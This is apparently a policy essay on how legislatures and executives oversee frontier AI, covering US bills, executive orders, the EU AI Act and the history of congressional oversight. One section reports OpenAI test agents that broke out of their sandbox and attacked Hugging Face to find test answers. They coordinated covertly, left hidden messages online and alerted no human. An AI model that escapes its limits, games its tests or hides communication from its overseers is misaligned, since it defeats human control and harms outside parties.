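On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Much of it concerned education, research, cybersecurity and jobs. The main safety duties would fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that build the most capable general-purpose models. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) pointed out that most businesses that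 only use AI would be unaffected.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the main requirements. Each large developer would publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and comply with it. Developers would also publish a report on every new model before or at its release, and tell a federal center about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says the draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage.

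Private auditors would do much of the checking. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these "independent verification organizations". Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and be audited every six months after that. The auditor would judge whether the company had followed its own framework and whether it was good enough.

Under the draft text from Lori Trahan's office (2026), a company could still release a model as soon as it had published the report, without waiting for an official or an auditor to approve it. The auditor could recommend corrections, but the draft leaves later regulations to determine when a company must make them. The listed fines are for violations such as failing to hire an auditor, refusing access or misreporting the results. If an auditor decided that a company's breach of the audit rules posed an imminent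 catastrophic risk, it would have seven days to refer the matter to the attorney general, who could then go to court. The company could continue in the meantime.

The companies would also choose and hire their auditors, who might then favor the companies that hire them. The draft includes rules on conflicts of interest and a power to revoke licenses to reduce this risk, but it would also protect auditors from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. That protection might encourage more firms to offer audits, but it would also remove a reason for auditors to be strict.

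In return for these duties, the draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development. States could still regulate the use of AI, and general laws would still apply. The transparency duties would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

This bar attracted the most opposition. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Accounts of the draft differ on which laws it would displace. The Examiner reports that a new Illinois law on the largest models would survive, but Roll Call cites a document from Trahan's office that lists Illinois's frontier safety law among those the draft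 would "federalize". The document probably better reflects what the sponsors intended.

Other objections had little to do with the states:

- NetChoice, a technology industry group, said that the "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk.
- Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that without federal staff to enforce them the rules would be "just words on paper".
- The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry.
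- House Democrats' own commission on AI thought that it fell short of the scale of the problem.

The industry's complaint and Public Citizen's could both be right, because an audit can be intrusive and still have no effect if nobody acts on its findings. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to pass the House, or even to leave committee.

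### The FRONTIER Act and rival bills

The sponsors revised the part on frontier models and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, compliance audits would be annual. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion that have also spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years would need a licensed organization to assess their risk management continuously.

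The most important addition would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue only if the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

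This bill comes closer to nuclear licensing than the June draft did, but it still puts the burden of proof on the government. A utility has to show that its reactor is safe enough to operate, while the secretary would have to show that a model was too dangerous to continue, probably using information mostly from the company. The time limits and hearings would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the process depends on the government noticing the danger before it causes harm.

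The bill's thresholds are another weakness. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If better methods let a small company build an equally dangerous model below those thresholds, Congress might have to pass another law to cover it.

The bill narrows preemption to new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though its summary gives no end date for the preemption. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Carson's group, ARI, was friendlier than it had been in June. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, considered the bill the most promising federal proposal so far because it would license auditors to judge each company's safety framework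 instead of writing technical standards into law. That flexibility is useful when the technology changes faster than Congress can amend a statute, but it also means the law's strictness would depend largely on auditing organizations that hardly exist yet.

Some rival proposals start from a different default. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers of advanced systems from releasing them without taking part in a federal testing program. It would also have the Department of Energy prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization, which would be a partial return to the approach of 1946. A proposal from the office of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, would instead impose a duty of care, requiring developers to prevent foreseeable harm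 to users, along with catastrophic-risk protocols for the largest companies.

None of these had become law by early December 2026. The June text was a discussion draft. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. That month Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. The only measure with a plausible chance before the November elections concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

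McMahon also faced competing proposals, but he had two advantages that the sponsors of the AI bills have lacked: one committee with authority over the whole subject and a president who wanted a law.

### What the executive has done without a statute

Presidents have acted by executive order in the meantime. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to make the most important AI companies report on their largest training runs and share safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The requirements had lasted less than 15 months, and Congress did not vote on imposing or removing them.

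Trump's own policy later became more cautious. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) points to two directives from early June 2026: an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. The order set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models. A company can ask in advance whether a model is likely to qualify.

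Keeping the threshold secret may stop companies from designing models to stay just under it, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. The executive branch also wants to use the products it is reviewing, a conflict that resembles the one Congress built into the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954. In May 2026, the Department of War, the new name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

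On October 4, 2026, a few days after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate government work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that Trump had not explained what powers it would have or who would oversee it. Early accounts also disagreed about its leadership. The News International counted four leaders, while Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) named only Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

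The Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, had members confirmed by the Senate, powers set out in a public statute, and a duty to keep a congressional committee informed. By contrast, a task force that a president creates by announcement has only the authority its members already hold in their other posts. It can begin work immediately, an advantage when a technology is moving this quickly, but the next president can abolish it just as fast.

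The lack of a statute can also hurt companies. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, says a restriction on foreign users led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw the affected models from all its users rather than risk breaking the rule. The FRONTIER Act would limit such improvised restrictions by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

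### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union, by contrast, has passed a single comprehensive law, the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at school. Providers must have these systems assessed against the Act's requirements before selling them, but in many cases they do the assessment themselves.

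Even a comprehensive statute can be out of date before it passes. The original proposal for the EU's AI Act focused on particular uses of AI, and ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating. They added a chapter on general-purpose models that requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers don't need a license to train or release such a model, so for the AI systems most likely to cause existential change, the European default is closer to the American one than the Act's reputation suggests, though Europe adds binding duties and fines.

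The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, less than a week before the original deadline.

One reading is that the legislature corrected a mistake. The technical standards on how to comply were late, and enforcing the duties without them would have hurt firms that were trying to obey. The lawmakers kept the duties but set new dates. In the same amendment, they banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026. A legislature that wanted only to please the industry would have had little reason to add the ban.

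The other reading is that the delay was a victory for the companies, many of which had lobbied for it. People whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan will wait at least 16 months longer for the law to protect them. Firms that prepared on time gained no advantage over those that did not. Late standards are also a weak justification for the delay if industry experts help to write them, because the industry can then benefit from its own slowness.

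Both readings are partly true, and which matters more cannot be determined from the text of the amendment. A second postponement would be strong evidence for the less generous reading. The delay is weaker evidence about control of the most dangerous systems, because the duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter and began to apply in August 2025.

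## Legislative committees: access to secrets and expertise

After a law passes, committees in most legislatures check whether officials and companies are following it and whether it still fits the technology. Each committee's members specialize in one subject. A committee first gathers information from documents, briefings, legally required reports, and people inside an organization who think something is wrong. Then it asks questions, often at a hearing where witnesses testify under oath. It can act on the answers by writing a new law, recommending a smaller budget, opposing a nominee, sending evidence to prosecutors, or embarrassing someone in public.

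A committee of the US Congress can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Defying one is contempt of Congress, a crime that carries up to a year in jail. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is part of the executive branch, which Congress is often investigating.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz disputed other scholars' complaint that Congress neglected oversight. They compared two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, a committee on its own initiative inspects a sample of an agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine an agency's decisions and to complain to the agency, the courts or Congress. Legislators step in when somebody complains.

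McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms to patrols. On patrol, legislators spend hours reviewing decisions that have harmed nobody, and voters give them little credit for it. With fire alarms, the people who object to a decision do most of the searching, and they are grateful to legislators who help them. On this account, much of the apparent neglect of oversight was a preference for the method that took less work.

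Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, works well for something like a late pension payment, because the pensioner notices. It fails when the work is secret, because people who live near a laboratory can't complain about an experiment they have never heard of, and an employee who tells them about classified work may go to prison. Complaints also tend to come after the harm has started, which may be too late. The most dangerous technologies therefore need patrols, in which legislators look for problems without waiting for complaints, but this is the oversight they have the least reason to do.

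### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress came closest to permanent, active oversight with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which it created in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and abolished in 1977. The committee had 18 members, nine from each chamber, and no party could hold more than five of a chamber's nine seats. Members did not have to give up another committee seat to join, so party leaders could appoint senior people, and many of them stayed for years. The committee averaged about 20 staff, while another 1946 law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks.

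Its formal powers were unusually broad, according to the Congressional Research Service:

- Every bill that mainly concerned atomic energy went to the joint committee, in both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to write legislation.
- The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and told every other agency to answer the committee's requests on the subject.
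- From 1955 it wrote a yearly authorization bill, which gives an agency permission to carry out a program but does not supply the money. By 1963 these bills covered everything the commission did.
- From 1951 it had a form of legislative veto, a power to cancel an executive action without passing a law.

The same 18 members of the joint committee drafted the bill for both chambers, so the House and Senate usually received identical reports and seldom disagreed. When they did, the negotiators for both sides came from the joint committee. The committee also insisted on seeing information while a decision was still pending, whereas most committees learn about decisions afterwards. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal concluded in a 1961 study that the committee influenced policy mainly by taking part in the executive's deliberations rather than by legislating.

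The committee could also influence who ran the commission. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953, withheld some information on the grounds that he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. Senator Clinton Anderson led the opposition to him, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. The committee's senators would not confirm his successor, John McCone, until he assured them that he shared the committee's view of how to run the commission. McCone later sided with the committee even against the president's budget policy.

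Other members of Congress knew far less. Stuart Symington, a Democrat from Missouri, served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years and was also a senior member of Foreign Relations. The military still refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where the United States kept nuclear weapons overseas. Symington joined the joint committee in 1971, reportedly for this reason, and only then learned how many weapons the country had, where they were and how the Pentagon bought them.

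Most of Congress had too little information to review decisions about nuclear weapons. From 1954, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could classify its own material and so keep it from other committees as well as foreign governments.

### The legislative veto and its end

The veto first covered exchanges of restricted data with other countries. Under the 1951 law, the commission had to submit any proposed exchange to the committee and wait 30 days while Congress was in session. Later amendments applied a similar procedure to some classification decisions, agreements with other countries and long-term electricity contracts. The committee seldom had to use the veto, because the commission usually settled disagreements first.

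The Supreme Court ended this kind of arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a suspension, and the House did so in 1975. The court held that the cancellation was an act of legislation, so it needed the approval of both chambers and had to go to the president, who could veto it. Justice Byron White pointed out in dissent that nearly 200 statutes contained similar provisions.

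Congress can still require an agency to report a decision and wait before acting on it. But to stop the decision, Congress has to pass a law, and if the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which would have been enough to stop them before *Chadha*. President Trump vetoed the resolutions, the Senate failed to override him, and the sales went ahead.

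A good argument for the decision is that a committee of 18 people, whom most Americans had no chance to vote for, should probably not be able to change national policy by itself. But the legislative veto let Congress delegate a difficult subject to experts while keeping a way to stop them. Without it, Congress has to choose between writing detailed rules in advance and giving the executive more discretion.

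### A shared mission

The joint committee had information, expertise and power, but it mostly used them to promote the technology. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, Senator McMahon, the committee's chairman, pressed Truman to develop the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an urgent program, and three of the five commissioners also opposed it. Truman approved the bomb in January 1950. Supporters have credited the committee with that decision.

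McMahon may have been right that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb anyway, as it soon did. But almost nobody else in Congress could examine his argument. The public learned about the American work on the bomb partly by accident, when Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the committee, mentioned it on television in November 1949.

The committee was equally enthusiastic about reactors. In the mid-1950s it pushed the commission to develop civilian nuclear power faster, and from 1957 it used authorization bills to start projects that the executive opposed. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the commission and the Pentagon, and especially disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, whose nuclear submarines and ships cost billions of dollars.

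Critics eventually called this capture. In 1976 Common Cause, a public advocacy group, described the committee as a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". The charge is fair about safety but slightly wrong about the committee's relationship with the commission. The committee often wanted more reactors and weapons than the commission did, so it was not simply doing what the commission told it. Both had the same goal, and neither had much reason to look for evidence against it.

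In the 1970s other members of Congress began to worry about reactor accidents, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. Some members of the joint committee shared these concerns, which left it less united. Congress split the commission in 1974, and other committees began to take over parts of the subject. The House removed the joint committee's legislative powers in January 1977, and both chambers voted to abolish it that August.

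Green and Rosenthal thought that the country would have spent substantially less on atomic energy if ordinary committees had handled it instead of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The joint committee was a success for people who wanted more reactors, but it is mostly a warning for anyone who wants Congress to slow down a dangerous technology. It shows that a legislature can create a well-informed overseer and still have nobody who asks whether the program should continue.

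### The intelligence committees

In the mid-1970s, congressional investigators found that American intelligence agencies had spied on citizens and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Both chambers copied from the atomic energy law the requirement that agencies keep their committees "fully and currently informed". Yet in 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". It suggested that Congress consider a joint committee like the one on atomic energy, but the Senate's reforms that October did not include one.

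The same wording has had less force for the intelligence committees, partly because they have fewer other powers. They can't veto agency decisions, and they share the subject with the committees on defense and appropriations. More members of Congress also know and care about intelligence than ever did about reactor physics, so they are less willing to defer to a small group. Presidents have also become more willing to refuse the committees' requests. The joint committee did well partly because the executive did not seriously contest its claims for most of its existence.

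Members who do learn a secret may be unable to use it. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but he could not legally say so. The public found out three months later, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, broke the law to raise the alarm by giving documents to journalists. Wyden's committee had known about the program for years, but Congress did not end the bulk collection until 2015, after the leak.

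The most important difference may be that the joint committee usually wanted its agency to have more money and more to do. Officials are more open with an ally than with an investigator. The joint committee's own history supports this explanation, since Strauss withheld information despite the same legal duty. Similarly, in 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly searched computer files that the Senate intelligence committee's staff were using to investigate the agency's torture of prisoners after 2001. If access depends on friendliness, a legislature will find it hard to have both full access and real independence.

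### Ongoing operations in six democracies

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared the legislative overseers of six countries to find out whether any could review a cyberweapon that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. It proposed that a government should have to notify its overseers within 72 hours of authorizing such a weapon, then checked whether existing law would allow the overseers to receive the notice.

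| Country | Does the overseer have access to secrets? | What limits its view of a current operation? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
| Britain | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that the operation is over |
| France | Yes | The law excludes ongoing operations and the instructions authorizing them |
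| Germany | Partly; the government must inform it but can refuse in some cases | Its authority does not cover the armed forces' cyber units |
| India | No legal right to classified briefings | It would first need a right of access |
| United States | Yes | The intelligence committees hear about covert action, but military cyber operations follow separate rules |

Legislative committees in five of the six countries have some access to classified material, but under current law perhaps only those in the United States could receive the proposed notice. Whether they could depends on which part of the government runs the operation. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive operation to kill or capture a particular person. It briefs the defense committees on offensive cyber operations once a quarter, but the briefing need not show who authorized any particular operation.

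Malik and colleagues describe the restriction as a bargain in which governments shared their secrets because legislators promised not to interfere with ongoing operations. Montesquieu similarly said that the legislature should examine how the executive had acted but should not be able to stop it. The restriction is sensible for a raid that lasts one night but less so for software that may spread for months, because "ongoing" could then cover the whole period in which review would be useful.

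The comparison is based on statutes, so it does not show what officials tell legislators informally. The team also did its own scoring. As a check, it used three copies of a language model to score the same laws, and only the United States qualified under those scores too. But the copies' scores matched the team's exactly in only 53% of cases, and copies of one model are less independent than three separate experts would be.

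Canada, which was not among the six, may have the most useful rule. A minister can stop its committee of parliamentarians from reviewing an ongoing operation only by deciding that the review would harm national security. The minister has to give reasons, and the restriction ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would combine this rule with immediate notice, so that someone outside the executive always has a record of the decision. Their 72-hour deadline would also partly solve the problem McCubbins and Schwartz identified, because each notice would alert legislators to a secret program they would otherwise have to look for themselves.

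### The Office of Technology Assessment

Access is of limited use to legislators who can't tell whether an answer is correct. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to give its committees scientific advice that did not come from the executive branch or industry. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, controlled it. Committees requested studies, and the staff convened a panel of outside experts and representatives of affected groups for each one. The reports usually set out several policy options and their likely effects, without recommending one.

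Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports and other studies before it closed in 1995, several of them on catastrophic technologies. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, spread over Washington on a clear, calm night, could kill one to three million people. Legislators could see from this estimate that a biological weapon could kill about as many people as a hydrogen bomb, and which weather conditions would make such an attack deadliest.

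The Office of Technology Assessment's independence sometimes made it unpopular. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. He concluded that the chance of a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office sent it to outside reviewers, who supported it, and kept it in print.

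Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment cost a little over $20 million a year. Its critics complained that its studies often took more than a year, sometimes arriving after the vote, and that other agencies could do the same work. Some conservatives also remembered the dispute over missile defense and thought the office leaned toward the Democrats. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, believed members could get advice from scientists directly. The House voted to save a smaller version of the office, but the final budget did not fund it.

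The complaint about speed was reasonable, and slowness would be a more serious problem with AI, because a report that took 18 months would now describe models that most users had stopped using. But Gingrich's alternative was worse, because a member who telephones a scientist has to know whom to call, and the scientist may work for the company selling the technology.

Two other congressional agencies have filled part of the gap. The Congressional Research Service explains existing research to members. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That year, in a study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration advised building on these agencies rather than reopening the old office.

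Supporters have tried repeatedly to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it, so it could do so by funding the office again. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $6 million for the office, but the full House never passed that bill, and the final spending law included no money for it. The main argument for reviving the office is its board. The Government Accountability Office has more staff and a good reputation, but the old office answered more directly to members of both parties, who chose many of its questions.

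### The 23 questions to OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity test, but they instead looked for the answers, which Hugging Face might have had. Twenty-nine House Democrats sent OpenAI a letter on August 10 with 23 questions and requested answers within two weeks (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They asked when the agents reached the internet, how often other models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year, and whether any model had left instructions to help later ones escape OpenAI's control.

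Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI said its own agent was responsible. This was a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and it worked because the agents had attacked another company. Outsiders would have had no similar way to notice an incident confined to OpenAI's computers. Investigators later found that agents had first crossed the company's internet boundary on May 26, and that its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5.

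OpenAI answered on August 31, a week late, by referring the members to its public statements, a conference presentation and an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had led the request, called the response "insufficient". According to his follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the investigators had six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They still found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, that about 700 had joined the attack, and that none had alerted a human.

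The unanswered questions included how many times OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, how the company had classified the models' risks beforehand, and whether it had told any government agency about the incident. Anthropic received a similar letter about its own security incidents and also gave only part of what the members had asked for, according to the Office of Rep. Casar (2026).

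Neither company broke the law by leaving questions unanswered. Republicans controlled the House, and members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). So Casar and his colleagues had to ask the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for hearings at which AI chief executives would "answer questions under oath" (letter from the Office of Rep. Casar).

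A minority in Congress still has some power to investigate. Rapallo (2026) describes its tools, which range from rights in the chambers' rules to collecting information elsewhere and publishing it in minority reports. Several of the formal rights are more useful against the executive than against a company. For example, a federal law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an agency, but the law does not cover companies such as OpenAI.

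Members of both parties can also request information together. On August 3, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A company has more reason to comply with a chairman's request, because his party can follow it with a subpoena.

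More questions followed in September, when the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter asking why OpenAI had missed almost 20,000 hidden messages that its agents left on public websites over a period of weeks, and whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. These are good questions, but OpenAI still did not have to answer them. That will change in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers and the committees' subpoena power.

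### A Senate committee on AI

Several committees now share responsibility for AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists, for example, a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, and a House subcommittee on courts, intellectual property, AI and the internet. Several committees may therefore oversee the same company, each with only part of the relevant information.

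Three Democratic senators have proposed a select committee on AI, which is a committee that a chamber sets up for a particular subject. Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026) reported in September that one of them, Ben Ray Luján, wanted a bipartisan panel to coordinate AI policy. Another, Ruben Gallego, asked the leaders of both parties for a committee after a former Anthropic researcher warned of an industry-wide rush to build AI that improves itself (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

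John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal on November 19 in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, during the contest to become the next majority leader. In the letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026), he suggested a committee that would "complement" the existing ones and have the "power and resources" to keep up with AI. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. The Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating the best approach.

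In his letter, Hickenlooper does not say whether the committee could write legislation or issue subpoenas, and these powers matter more than its name. In the Senate, the intelligence committee can send bills to the floor, but the Special Committee on Aging can only study issues and make recommendations. A committee that merely complements the others would be much weaker than the joint committee on atomic energy. That could be an advantage if it left other senators free to investigate and disagree. Many members of Congress want American companies to stay ahead of China in AI, much as the joint committee wanted to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, so a single powerful committee might develop the same blind spot.

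Membership matters for the same reason. Hickenlooper told his colleagues that the committee would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI. This argument may help him win their votes, but it would give Republicans less reason to take part, and a committee that only one party supports could disappear when the majority next changes.

Committees must also decide how much to do in public. In 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of private meetings at which senators heard from AI executives, researchers and advocates. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a "consequential mistake". Most of what senators need to know about AI policy is not classified, and outsiders can't correct a misleading answer they never hear. Private meetings can encourage candor, however, and some details about dangerous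 models should stay secret. A committee could hold public hearings by default and close them when a witness must describe, for instance, how to bypass a particular safeguard.

### Threats to investigators and the contractor order

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 led to a dispute over investigations before the new Congress had met. On November 9 the White House counsel, Will Scharf, wrote to warn Robert Garcia, who will chair the House oversight committee, that the investigations Democrats had previewed "may cross the line into blatant criminality" (Vladeck, 2026, *264. Congressional Oversight Isn’t a Crime*). Two days later Aaron Reitz, a federal prosecutor in Texas, began sending letters to Garcia and four Democratic senators, including Blumenthal, telling them to preserve records. Reitz cited two criminal civil rights laws and said he was conducting a "preliminary inquiry" into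 their planned committee work.

On November 20 President Trump signed an order titled *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). It requires federal contractors to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, according to Wakeman's *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (2026). Contractors that disobey could lose their contracts and be suspended from future federal work, CBS News reported in *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House* (2026).

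The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as protection against "congressional overreach". Part of this position has legal support. The Supreme Court has held that a congressional investigation needs a legitimate legislative purpose and that Congress may not expose people's private affairs just for the sake of exposure. It has also recognized executive privilege, which protects some confidential communications within the executive branch. Contractors often hold such material, and the privilege would protect much less if a committee could simply demand it from them.

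Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks the threats of prosecution are empty. He argues that the letters describe Congress's power to investigate much more narrowly than the Supreme Court ever has. The real limits on that power have always been enforced through civil disputes over subpoenas, but the letters treat them as a matter for criminal law. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members from prosecution for their legislative work, would almost certainly defeat such a case. Vladeck seems right about the courts, but the threats can still discourage a cautious member or the staff who do most of the work.

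The contractor order could have more effect, because it puts pressure on companies rather than on legislators. *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that companies must choose between risking the survival of their business now and facing contempt proceedings later. *Congressional Oversight, Federal Contractors, and the Specter of an Executive Order* (Ahdout, 2026) also warns that the order may force them to risk contempt. Most companies would probably obey the White House, because it can end a contract quickly, while a contempt case needs a vote in Congress and then a Justice Department willing to prosecute. Congress can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but that may take years.

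The order could affect oversight of AI because the government is an important customer. Eight AI companies agreed in May to provide systems for the Department of War's classified networks. A narrow reading of the order would cover confidential government material that these companies hold, which the executive can reasonably protect. A broad reading could delay or block a committee's request for a company's own safety tests and incident records, including answers to the questions OpenAI left open in August.

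## Public money: refusing to pay for a weapon or program

A company or agency that needs the legislature's money can't as easily leave a committee's questions unanswered for months. The US Constitution lets the Treasury pay out only what Congress has appropriated by law. In *The Federalist 58*, Madison called this power over money "the most complete and effectual weapon" a constitution could give the people's representatives.

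Congress has to renew most appropriations every year. If it does nothing, an agency has no money for its program, and an official who knowingly spends anyway commits a crime. Inaction therefore tends to restrain programs, especially new ones. When Congress misses its budget deadline, it usually passes a stopgap law that keeps existing programs running at last year's rate and forbids new ones.

Congress can refuse all money for a weapon or program, require reports on how an agency spends it, or attach a condition, typically in a clause that begins "None of the funds". A condition has to become law, but it is part of a large bill that also pays for things the president wants, and the president can only veto the whole bill. A single chamber can also insist on a condition, because no bill passes until both agree.

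### Chemical and biological weapons

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an army test range in Utah after an aircraft released nerve agent there. Most members of Congress knew little about the program behind the test. Muskie (1969), a senator from Maine, told his colleagues that gas and germ warfare had until recently sounded like science fiction. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, began asking questions after he saw a television documentary on the subject. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, quotes an editorial that took up his questions and asked why, if the program was purely defensive, the government had never told Americans what to do in a nerve gas attack.

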